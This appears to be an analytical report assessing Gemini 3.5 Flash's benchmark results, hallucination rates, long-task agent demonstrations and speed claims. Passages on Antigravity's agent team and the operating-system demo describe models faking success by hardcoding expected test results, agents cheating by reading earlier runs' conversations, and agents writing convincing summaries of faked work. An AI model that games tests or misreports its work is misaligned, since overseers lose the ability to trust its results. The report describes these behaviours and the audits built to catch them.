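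Terminal-Bench Hard consisted of 44 tasks from an August 2025 version of the benchmark, including modernizing a COBOL program, installing Windows XP and getting the game Doom to run on a MIPS processor. Each model made 132 attempts, three per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 54 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 71. If the attempts were independent, the difference of 12.9 percentage points would have a standard error of about six points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

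All the testers used the Terminus 2 harness, so the harness cannot explain why their Terminal-Bench results conflict. However, they did not all use the same limits. Artificial Analysis stopped an attempt at Terminal-Bench Hard after 100 steps or one million input tokens. When it moved to Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June, it raised the step limit to 250 and removed the token limit.

A limit on total input tokens disadvantages a model that takes many steps, because the harness resends the whole history each time. If every step added 2,000 tokens to the history, the total input would be 240,000 tokens after 15 steps and more than 2.5 million after 50. The model would pass the one-million limit at step 32.

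In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 60 of the 89 tasks, but 3.5 Flash used an average of 2.47 million tokens per task, ten times as many as 3.1 Pro's 247,000. At that rate, a typical attempt by 3.5 Flash could have reached Artificial Analysis' limit, while 3.1 Pro would rarely have come near it.

The limits may not have lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench Hard. A few extremely long attempts can raise a model's average token use, so many of its successful attempts may have been short enough to finish within the limits. Artificial Analysis also reports that the limits mostly stopped models that were already stuck in a loop, and that it saw no consistent effect on performance. That finding covers models in general, though, and Gemini 3.5 Flash could be an exception because it used ten times as many tokens as its rival. Only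 a rerun without the limits would show whether they affected its score.

The choice of tasks probably matters too. Terminal-Bench Hard was older than the versions Google and Vals AI used, and half their size. The token limit cannot explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's smaller lead on SciCode, where the model does not work as an agent. It writes Python code for one step of a problem at a time, using background notes written by scientists. The lead suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro was somewhat better at this kind of programming.

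Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to have coded about as well as 3.1 Pro when it had no limit on steps, but worse when it had a tight limit or had to write the code directly. The other outside tests do not show a clear advantage for either model. Vals AI found a tie on one test and a lead of three tasks on another. Epoch AI found a lead of three points on SWE-bench Verified, but repeated runs of a single agent can differ by that much.

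Gemini 3.5 Flash would have finished slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index if the two had tied on coding. Coding made up a quarter of version 4.0, so the ten-point deficit there lowered 3.5 Flash's overall score by about 2.5 points, more than the 1.9 points by which it trailed.

### How often did it make up an answer?

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model can recall facts and whether it declines to answer when it can't. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. They have short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know. One answer is the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, to one decimal place.

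The model cannot use search or any other tool. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and to decline rather than give a wrong answer. A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When Gemini 3.5 Flash came out, the grader was also a Google model, but it had a reference answer for every question, which left little room for favoritism.

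Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from these marks:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or got partially right.
- The Omniscience Index is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100.

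Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines the hallucination rate in the same way. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate was 61%, down from 92% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so 61% is not the share of all its answers that were false.

The Batch gives Gemini 3.5 Flash an Omniscience Index of 23, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones per 100 questions. If the model answered *c* of 100 questions correctly, it answered 0.61 × (100 − *c*) incorrectly. The difference is 23 when *c* is about 52. Artificial Analysis lists accuracies of 54% and 55% for the two older models, and their other numbers can be calculated from these.

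| Per 100 questions | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 42 | 4 | 92% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52 | 29 | 19 | 61% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | about 49% | 33 |

Gemini 3 Flash almost never declined to answer, and nearly always gave a wrong answer when it could not give a correct one. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions because it declined more often. Its accuracy fell slightly, as The Decoder also noted. Of the questions it attempted, it got up to 36% wrong, compared with up to 44% for Gemini 3 Flash.

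This was a real improvement in reliability, but from a poor starting point. Grok 4.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro both had hallucination rates of 25%. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B. The Omniscience Index is a better overall measure because it also rewards correct answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored three points below Claude Opus 4.7 on the index and ten below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

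These figures show how the model responded when it could not answer correctly from memory. The questions are deliberately obscure and the model could not look anything up, so none of the figures is an error rate for everyday use.

### Epoch AI's tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, scores models on its own combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page lists a score of 155, one point below Gemini 3.1 Pro and two above Gemini 3 Pro. The model ranked 9th of 188 at its release but had fallen to 44th of 242 by November 2026, tied with eight others.

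| Epoch AI result | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 155 | 156 | 153 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27% | 27% | – |
| OTIS Mock AIME 2024–2025 | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 76% | 73% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 66% | 74% | – |
| Chess Puzzles | 45% | 51% | – |

The two newer models were practically equal in mathematics and science. Both solved 27% of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the research-level and hardest part of that mathematics benchmark. The best score on this tier has since reached 100%. Both models scored close to the maximum on OTIS Mock AIME, a much easier test with problems in the style of an American school competition.

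Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. The score is good evidence that it could program well.

The largest difference was on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored eight points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was also three points less accurate on AA-Omniscience. Both results suggest that it had stored fewer facts. Connecting the model to Search could partly make up for the missing knowledge.

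### What people preferred

Arena.ai ranks models by asking people to compare two responses without knowing which model wrote which, then turning their votes into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of the comparisons between them.

On 24 May, The Batch listed Gemini 3.5 Flash ninth on Arena for text, with a rating of 1,480, and tenth for web development, with 1,506. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 held the top three places in both. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked a little higher on the Intelligence Index, but Arena measures people's preferences, and people can favor a clear or attractive response even when a stricter test would find a mistake in it.

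In the text ranking, Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in mathematics with a rating of 1,521 but only 31st in coding with 1,507. The ratings are close despite the gap in rank because each category has its own scale, and many models scored high in coding. The low coding rank agrees more with the Coding Index than with Google's table. But people judged the answers by reading them, so the ranking does not capture the advantage an agent gains from running and correcting its code.

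### Academic tests

Researchers at universities and elsewhere have since run narrower tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash, with mixed results. On Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for AI agents, it scored 79.2% on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.2%. On τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from airline customers, 3.5 Flash scored 80.8% and 3.1 Pro scored 82.1%. HAL also rates how dependable the agents are, and on both tests 3.5 Flash was slightly less consistent than 3.1 Pro but slightly more robust.

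*M-GATE* (2026) tests grammar and translation in several languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.73 at the "minimal" thinking level, the same as Gemini 3 Flash at that level and the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains that Artificial Analysis measured were mostly in agentic work, so unsurprisingly they did not carry over to short language tasks with almost no reasoning.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's worst result comes from *CLASHarness* (October 2026), a paper on conflicts between several agents in computer use. At the "high" setting, the model passed only 3.0% of the tasks (±0.7 points), compared with 12.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.5% for its direct successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were difficult for every model, and even Claude Opus 5 passed only 25.2%. With partial credit, Gemini 3.5 Flash still trailed the other two Gemini models, with a mean score of 25.9% compared with 48.7% for 3.1 Pro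 and 58.6% for 3.6 Flash.

A developer could not have predicted this poor result from Google's table or the Intelligence Index. Google had measured 3.5 Flash two points ahead of 3.1 Pro on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and Artificial Analysis gave 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash the same overall score of 50. Computer use was a preview feature of 3.5 Flash, so the model may have worked poorly with the researchers' software. It may also have been bad at noticing that another agent had changed something.

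## How well does it carry out long tasks?

Gemini 3.5 Flash was much better at long tasks than Google's earlier models. On one test of professional work it came first, more than nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, although it failed over half its attempts. Google also used it to run a team of agents that wrote a simple operating system from a single prompt. This shows that it could keep a very large project going, but not how often it would succeed.

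### Why long tasks are hard

Even a small error rate matters over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and every step must be right, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* to the power *n*. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 90% chance of completing ten steps, a 37% chance of completing 100, and about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000.

An agent is much more likely to finish a long task if it catches its mistakes. If tests reveal nine out of ten errors and the agent repairs every error it finds, the share of steps left with an error falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%.

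The formula holds only if errors are independent, and in practice they often aren't. An agent that misreads the requirements at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong result. It may also write tests based on the same misreading, so the tests pass.

Long tasks also make it harder for an agent to keep track of earlier work, because its history grows with every step. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored poorly on MRCR at a million tokens, which suggests that an agent whose history approached that limit could easily overlook a decision it had made hours earlier.

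### How Antigravity divides the work

Antigravity 2.0, which Google released on the same day as the model, lets an agent give parts of a task to subagents. Each subagent has its own context window, so the main agent doesn't have to hold every detail. According to Google's description of the feature, as copied in Aha! Mind's *Subagents, Hooks, Scheduled Tasks, Agent Management, Voice, and Much More*, the process works like this:

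1. The main agent starts a subagent. It can choose a built-in role, make a copy of itself with the same instructions, or write a new goal for the task at hand.
2. The subagent inherits the main agent's tools and permissions, so it cannot do anything the main agent could not.
3. If several subagents need to work separately, Antigravity gives each one a Git worktree, which is its own working copy of the project's files.
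4. The subagents run in the background while the user continues talking to the main agent. A separate process checks on them regularly and copies their messages into a progress log.
5. When all the subagents have finished, the background process ends and Antigravity removes the extra copies.

Separate copies stop agents from overwriting each other's work, but the pieces still have to fit together at the end.

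Google also offered an Antigravity agent through its API, running on Google's own servers. According to Google's release notes, the first version's file tool could only rewrite whole files, and the agent had to search with typed commands because it had no search tool. Each full rewrite could damage lines that the model did not mean to change, and a long project involves many edits. In September, Google released a version that could replace selected lines.

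### A team with seven roles

For its largest demonstrations, Google built a more elaborate team from the same features. Google (2026) lists seven roles:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Sentinel | Clarifies the user's request, starts the Orchestrator and watches over the project |
| Orchestrator | Divides the project into milestones, starts other subagents and combines their reports |
| Explorer | Studies the requirements and earlier logs, then writes a strategy |
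| Worker | Writes the code, builds it and runs tests |
| Reviewer | Checks the design, unusual cases and whether the parts fit together |
| Critic | Tries to make the program fail and looks for gaps in the tests |
| Auditor | Looks for faked results |

Suppose the next milestone is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files. The Orchestrator sends an Explorer to write a strategy, then gives it to a Worker. Once the Worker has written the code, a Reviewer checks that other parts of the system can use it. A Critic tries difficult cases, such as saving a file to a full disk. An Auditor then checks that the code stores data rather than just returning the answers the tests expect.

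The Orchestrator has to run longer than any other agent except the Sentinel, so its context window could fill up. Google's solution was to replace the Orchestrator regularly. It counts the subagents it has started and, when the count reaches a set limit, writes the state of the project to files. It then stops its background tasks, starts a successor with the same goals and permissions, and shuts down. The successor has only the information in those files, so any decision the old Orchestrator failed to record could be lost.

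A subagent can also get stuck, for example in an endless loop or while waiting for a program that never responds. Subagents therefore update progress files, and a scheduled job checks when each file last changed. If a file has gone too long without an update, the Sentinel restarts that subagent.

Google added the Auditor because models sometimes fake success when a task is too hard. They may put the expected test result directly into the program, or write code that passes the tests without doing the work. The Auditor checks the code for such tricks, and the Sentinel cannot report that the project is finished until after a final audit.

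mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) argues that agents with different goals expose errors that many copies of one agent would all miss. That is plausible, but in the operating system project every role ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A Reviewer could easily share the Worker's misunderstanding of a problem.

Most users did not have this team, which Google offered as a research preview to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, through a command called /teamwork-preview. *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, a post on Google's developer forum, complains about Gemini 3.5 Flash's work on an ordinary long task, checking whether a proposed AI architecture was feasible. According to the post, the model kept summarizing its history and checking its work in an endless loop, and never started a subagent. One complaint can't show how common this was, but Google's scheduled checks were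 meant to stop this kind of failure.

### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA tests whether an agent can produce finished professional work. It uses tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering nine large sectors of the US economy. Epoch AI says OpenAI chose 44 occupations, the highest-earning in each sector that people do mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped develop the full set of 1,320 tasks.

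Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. The model works in a loop through Artificial Analysis's harness, Stirrup, which lets it run commands and browse the web. It must deliver files such as documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets. A judge then compares two models' work on the same task, without knowing which model produced which, and picks a winner or declares a tie.

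Artificial Analysis turns these results into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above its opponent has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a tie as half a win. Gemini 3.5 Flash was rated 342 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its expected win rate against that model was 88%. The table below applies the formula to ratings from early June 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Flash was rated 1656.

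| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected win rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1204 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1314 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1676 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1753 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 21% |

The ratings have a margin of error of roughly 30 points in each direction. Within those ranges, Gemini 3.5 Flash would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro 84% to 91% of the time and GPT-5.5 27% to 43% of the time. It is therefore clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and behind GPT-5.5, but the small gap between it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance.

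When Artificial Analysis added GDPval-AA to its index, it used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the outputs, which might have biased the results in favor of outputs from Google models. That would not explain Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead over two other Gemini models, but it could have helped the model against GPT-5.5 and Claude, in which case it trailed them by more than the scores show. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a panel of judges and a new scale, so current ratings are not comparable with these.

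A high rating also does not mean that an employer would accept the work, because GDPval-AA compares models only with each other. In the original GDPval, human experts compared each model's output with a professional's.

Artificial Analysis rated the model at 1659 on "medium" thinking and 1656 on "high", which is effectively a tie. At "minimal" it dropped to 1440, still 126 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning helped up to a point, but the lead at "minimal" suggests that something else must have made it a better agent. One reason may be persistence, since Artificial Analysis found that it took many more turns than Gemini 3 Flash in agentic tests, which also raised the cost.

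### APEX-Agents-AA

APEX-Agents-AA is a benchmark of long tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Gemini 3.5 Flash took first place with 47.1%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 37.7%, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

The tasks require an agent to work across several applications, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. The current version has 452 tasks, and each model attempts every task three times. Artificial Analysis checks the resulting files against a list of requirements written for each task. The score is the average success rate per attempt, so a model that succeeds only once in three tries doesn't get full credit for the task.

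The lead is probably too large to be due to chance. If the test had the same 452 tasks in May, and the repeated attempts added no information, the 9.4-point lead would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. The repeats do add some information, so the real uncertainty is smaller.

GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash on GDPval-AA but lost to it on APEX-Agents-AA, possibly in part because the two are scored differently. GDPval-AA's judge compares two reports and can reward better writing or presentation, whereas APEX-Agents-AA uses a rubric that mainly gives credit for meeting the stated requirements. The subjects also differ. APEX-Agents-AA covers only three professions, one of them in finance, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also beat GPT-5.5 on Vals AI's test of financial analysis.

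The model ranked first but still failed 53% of attempts. A bank or law firm could have used it to produce drafts, but someone would have had to check each one.

### The operating system

In one Google demonstration, agents using the model built an operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free version of the 1993 game Doom. The agents wrote the kernel (the core that manages the computer's memory and running programs), the filesystem and the drivers for the screen and keyboard. Google reports that it gave them one prompt and no later guidance or corrections, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not do the same task.

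| Measure | Google's figure |
|---|---|
| Subagents | 93 |
| Calls to the model | 15,314 |
| Input tokens, excluding cached ones | Over 339 million |
| All tokens, including cached input, reasoning and output | Over 2.6 billion |
| Cost at API prices | $916.92 |
| Time | 12 hours |

The time comes from Google's post on X, which mcp.directory quotes. That works out to about one call every three seconds, but a call can last much longer than that, so the rate doesn't show that the agents mostly took turns, as mcp.directory concludes. If the average call took 30 seconds, ten or eleven agents would have been working at any moment. Google's post describes the 93 subagents as parallel, but they may not all have been running at once.

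Almost all the tokens were instructions, code, test results and earlier history that the model reread. Each call used about 170,000 tokens on average, and the total cost implies that the model wrote only around 8 million tokens in the whole project, including its reasoning.

The project took 15,314 calls, so it depended heavily on catching errors. If every call had needed to be right, each would have had to be more than 99.995% reliable for even a 50% chance of success. The agents almost certainly made many mistakes and recovered from them. The project is better evidence of the model's endurance than any of the shorter benchmarks.

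The operating system is weaker evidence of originality. Google acknowledges that basic operating systems are a common project for computer science students and that many are publicly available, so Gemini 3.5 Flash's training data probably included some. The system also lacked support for floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers), hardware acceleration, complex multi-threading and sandboxing, which isolates programs from one another. Google described it as "barebones", though The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn’t just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026) called it "a full OS".

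The agents' first apparent success was false. Google noticed that they had finished suspiciously fast and found that they had been reading conversations from earlier runs, which its staff had forgotten to delete. It then added safeguards against cheating and restarted the project. Google deserves credit for disclosing this, but the episode also shows that people were checking the work, even though they did not guide the successful run.

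Google's account leaves out how many runs failed before or after that success, so the success rate is unknown. The "single prompt" was also only what the user typed. Google's engineers had already written many thousands of lines of instructions to organize the team.

It is also unclear whether the drivers were part of the original task. *The Day AI Became Its Own CTO*, an entry in a writing contest about Google I/O, says that Doom failed on stage because the system had no keyboard or video drivers, and that the agents then wrote them. Google's article includes the drivers in the original task. The stage demonstration may have shown an earlier version or a separate run, but if the agents needed a further instruction to write the drivers, the system shown on stage was not built from one prompt alone.

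### AlphaZero and smaller projects

Google also asked its agents to reproduce AlphaZero from the research paper. Google reports that the agents wrote the training software, trained a neural network through self-play on groups of TPU chips and built an app for playing against the trained network. The software could run on a small local machine or across many chips, and the larger training run used a 9×9 board.

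This task tested more than the ability to write a working program, because a mistake in the training software can make the network learn to play badly without causing a crash. The natural test is therefore how well the finished program plays, but Google gives no rating or match results and describes the system only as a "light, playable version" of AlphaZero.

The amount of human help in the AlphaZero project is also unclear. Google's article mentions "minimal human input", so there was some. The article credits a team of agents, while the launch announcement credits two agents and gives a time of six hours. These may be separate runs. Google published no token count or cost for either, so the project is harder to assess than the operating system.

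The agents went on to build a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform. Google considered all three usable starting points, but below commercial products in quality, scale and security. Other demonstrations covered more ordinary tasks, which many businesses would have found more useful than a new operating system. The Google launch announcement shows the model converting an old, disorganized codebase to Next.js, a modern framework for websites. The later *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action* (Thompson, 2026) shows it renaming and sorting a collection of files.

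### What supervision involved

Google claimed that the model could reliably carry out multi-step work under supervision, a narrower claim than its demonstrations might suggest. According to Google's beginner's guide to Antigravity, a supervising user could require the agent to ask before it ran a command or opened a file. With the /plan command, the agent first wrote an implementation plan, which the user could comment on or approve. After the work, the agent might provide a summary, screenshots and a comparison of the old and new code.

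Users could also give up most of this control. A setting called "Always Proceed" let the agent continue without waiting for a review of its plan. The /goal command told it to approve its own plan and work until it finished, without asking questions, according to Aha! Mind's copy of the announcement. Scheduled tasks always used Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Google considered the model suitable for at least some unattended work.

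A careful user would have had to read the code or run separate tests to verify a bug fix, although the guide presents the agent's summaries and screenshots as a way to do so without reading the code. An agent that fakes a test result can also write a convincing summary of its success, and Google needed an Auditor to look for this in its own agents.

Google gave no success rate for supervised work and did not say how often a user would need to step in, so the word "reliably" has little measured support. The best independent figure is 47.1% on APEX-Agents-AA, where the agents worked without help. Supervision would presumably raise that score.

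### Customer examples

The launch announcement names six companies that were using or trying the model. The descriptions below are Google's.

| Company | Task | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Macquarie Bank | Reading documents of over 100 pages to speed up customer onboarding | Piloting |
| Salesforce | Automating business tasks with several subagents | Integrating |
| Xero | Collecting supplier information for US 1099 tax forms | Deploying |
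| Shopify | Forecasting merchants' growth with parallel subagents | Running |
| Databricks | Finding and diagnosing problems in large datasets | Using |
| Ramp | Reading complex invoices | Helping |

None of these examples includes a measured result. Google says Shopify's forecasts are more accurate, for instance, but not by how much or compared with what. Macquarie's was only a pilot, and Salesforce was still adding the model to its product. The announcement appeared on the day of release, so the six companies could have had only early access.

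A task's duration can be a poor measure of how much work an agent does. Google describes Xero's example as a workflow lasting several weeks, but much of that time could be spent waiting for suppliers to reply to requests for information, and the agent might need only a few dozen steps in a month. Building the operating system took half a day and more than 15,000 calls, so it is a far harder test of endurance.

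### The late arrival of computer use

Gemini 3.5 Flash got Google's Computer Use tool on 24 June, after a five-week wait. The wait mattered because many long office tasks involve programs that an agent can use only through the screen. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* recommended the tool for long-horizon work such as continuous software testing and tasks that span several professional applications.

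In the same announcement, Google describes computer use as previously available only in a separate Gemini 2.5 model, but its release notes show that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gained the tool in January. A developer who had used Gemini 3 Flash to build an agent that operates a screen therefore could not move it to Gemini 3.5 Flash at launch without losing that function. Antigravity users were less affected because they could use the /browser command to start a subagent that operated Chrome.

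## Is it four times faster than its rivals?

At launch, Gemini 3.5 Flash generated text about four times as fast as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which supports Google's claim, but only about twice as fast as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also generated far more text on each task. Artificial Analysis estimates that it finished a typical benchmark task in about three-quarters of the time GPT-5.5 took, but took longer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

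### The models Google compared

Google wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash was "4 times faster than other frontier models" in output speed, the number of tokens a model produces per second once it starts generating output. The announcement does not name those models or give any speeds, and Google's methodology document does not cover speed.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, repeated the claim at I/O. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, illustrated it with a chart of output speed against the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The chart included GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" reasoning and Claude Opus 4.7 at "max". Upadhyay (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Is Here, Google's Strongest Agentic & Coding Model Yet*, gives speeds for these models and attributes them to Artificial Analysis tests of 13 May, six days before the release.

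| Model | Output tokens per second | Gemini 3.5 Flash's speed relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 289 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 135 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 4.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 4.3 times |

These numbers fit the claim so well that they are probably its source. Neither Google's edited text nor the transcript of the speech, *Sundar Pichai Opening Remarks* (2026), includes the figure of 289, though it may have been on the slide.

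The claim holds only if "other frontier models" excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which DeepMind's chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called "our latest frontier model", according to The Next Web. Grok 4.3 is also a problem for the claim, because it scored only two points below Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Intelligence Index and generated text almost as fast. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis's data, lists Grok at 212 tokens per second on 7 June and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222.

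Google was right that the combination of speed and ability was unusual. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reported that every model with a higher index score ran substantially slower, except Qwen 3.7 Max, which came out the same week. Several models were faster, including the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 317 tokens per second, but they were less capable.

### Why the measured speeds differ

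Published speeds for Gemini 3.5 Flash range from 289 tokens per second down to 45.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Tokens per second | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, in Upadhyay | 13 May | 289 | Output speed before release |
| Artificial Analysis | 19 May | Over 280 | Output speed with early access |
| The Batch | Late May | 204 | Not stated |
| MEO Advisors | 7 June | 222 | Artificial Analysis's median |
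| Batra, "minimal" thinking | 20 May | 122 | Visible tokens over the whole request |
| Batra, "medium" thinking | 20 May | 45 | Visible tokens over the whole request |

The first four figures probably differ mainly because the service's speed changed. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis tested each service every three hours until November and published the median of the past 72 hours, using prompts of about 10,000 tokens. The two highest figures predate the model's public release, and heavier traffic afterwards may have slowed it down. At 204 to 222 tokens per second, it would have been about three times as fast as GPT-5.5, assuming GPT-5.5 had stayed at 71.

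Artificial Analysis otherwise used a reasonably fair method. It counted every model's output with the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so a model could not appear faster by using shorter tokens. It also forbids companies to give its tests special treatment, and uses separate accounts to check for this. It runs the tests from a Google data center, which could shorten the delay before a Google model responds, but its measure of output speed did not include that delay at the time.

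The last two figures come from *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni* (Batra, 2026). Batra, a researcher, asked for a 400-word essay and divided the visible tokens by the total time. At the "medium" setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,616 reasoning tokens and 443 visible ones in 9.77 seconds, so the reasoning added to the time but not to the token count. Counting all 2,059 tokens gives 211 per second, close to the figures from The Batch and MEO Advisors.

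The same correction raises Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 tokens per second to 117, so Gemini 3.5 Flash was 1.8 times as fast in this test. At the "minimal" setting, it wrote no reasoning tokens. The speed of 122 tokens per second is low because a delay of about a second at the start took up a large part of the 3.84-second request.

### How it might have reached that speed

Google did not explain how it made the model so fast. One limit on any language model's speed is how fast its chips can read memory, because they have to read the parameters they need for each token the model produces. *Gemini 3.5 Flash looks good for how fast it is*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, estimates this limit for Google's TPUv7 chips.

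Reading all 192 gigabytes of the chip's fast memory takes about 25 milliseconds, so the chip can do it about 40 times a second. If the model predicts several tokens at once, its speed might triple to 120 tokens per second. It could reach 200 to 300 if more than half the memory stayed mostly unused, because each reading would take less than half as long. This estimate is speculative because Google did not disclose the model's size or which chips ran it.

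### The version "12 times faster"

At I/O, Google also announced a separately optimized version of Gemini 3.5 Flash for Antigravity. Pichai described it as 12 times faster than other frontier models and said Antigravity users could "get a taste" of it that day. Twelve times the speeds given above for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would be about 800 to 850 tokens per second.

Neither version of the speech gives a measured speed. The Next Web reported Google's assurance that quality was equivalent, but gave no test results to support it. The ordinary model's benchmark scores and speeds are therefore weak evidence about this version, and a developer using the standard API should not have expected the ordinary model to run 12 times as fast as a rival.

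While presenting Google's new chips in the keynote, Pichai showed a model generating a simple game at nearly 1,500 tokens per second, a third, even higher figure. *Sundar Pichai Opening Remarks* identifies the model only as "an upcoming Flash model", so this was not a measurement of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### From output speed to a finished task

How long a user waits depends on more than output speed. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token. For some reasoning models, the first token is part of the reasoning, so the answer may start much later. Time per task is the average time a model takes to finish one benchmark task, including its reasoning.

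If a task requires 10,000 output tokens, a model that writes 280 tokens per second needs 36 seconds, and one that writes 70 needs 143. The table below adds other causes of delay one at a time. The added times and token counts are hypothetical.

| Situation | At 280 tokens per second | At 70 tokens per second | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model writes 10,000 tokens | 36 s | 143 s | 4.0 times |
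| Each also waits 20 seconds for tools | 56 s | 163 s | 2.9 times |
| The faster model writes 20,000 tokens instead | 91 s | 163 s | 1.8 times |
| It also takes 20 extra turns, with a one-second delay each | 111 s | 163 s | 1.5 times |

The 20-second wait for tools is a realistic share of the slower model's total time. On AA-Briefcase, a test of agentic office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that tools took about 12% of the total time. Most of the rest depended on how much the models wrote, how many turns they took and how fast they ran. An agent that waits for a long software build would gain much less from faster output.

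Extra turns were a problem for Gemini 3.5 Flash in agentic tests, but Artificial Analysis found that it produced about as many output tokens as Gemini 3 Flash across the Intelligence Index (73 million versus 72 million). Its output was about 70% faster, so it should still have finished most work sooner than Gemini 3 Flash. But its rivals often completed tasks with far fewer tokens.

### Time per task

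In July 2026, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3.5 Flash's average time per task at 2.7 minutes. The table combines that result with figures for other models that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 16 June, when it introduced the same version of the index.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Minutes per task | Relative to Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | High | 1.5 | 0.6 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 1.6 | 0.6 times |
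| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 2.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Xhigh | 3.7 | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Max | 6.4 | 2.4 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Max | 13.5 | 5.0 times |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of these models to take at least four times as long as Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5, one of the models in Google's comparison, took only 1.4 times as long. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is supposed to be slower than 3.5 Flash, was considerably faster.

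The reason is that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote more tokens. At 222 to 280 tokens per second, it would write 36,000 to 45,000 tokens in 2.7 minutes. At the speeds measured in May, GPT-5.5 would write about 16,000 in its 3.7 minutes and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 13,000 in its 1.6 minutes. These estimates are rough because speeds changed from week to week, but they suggest that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote two to three times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and around three times as many as 3.1 Pro.

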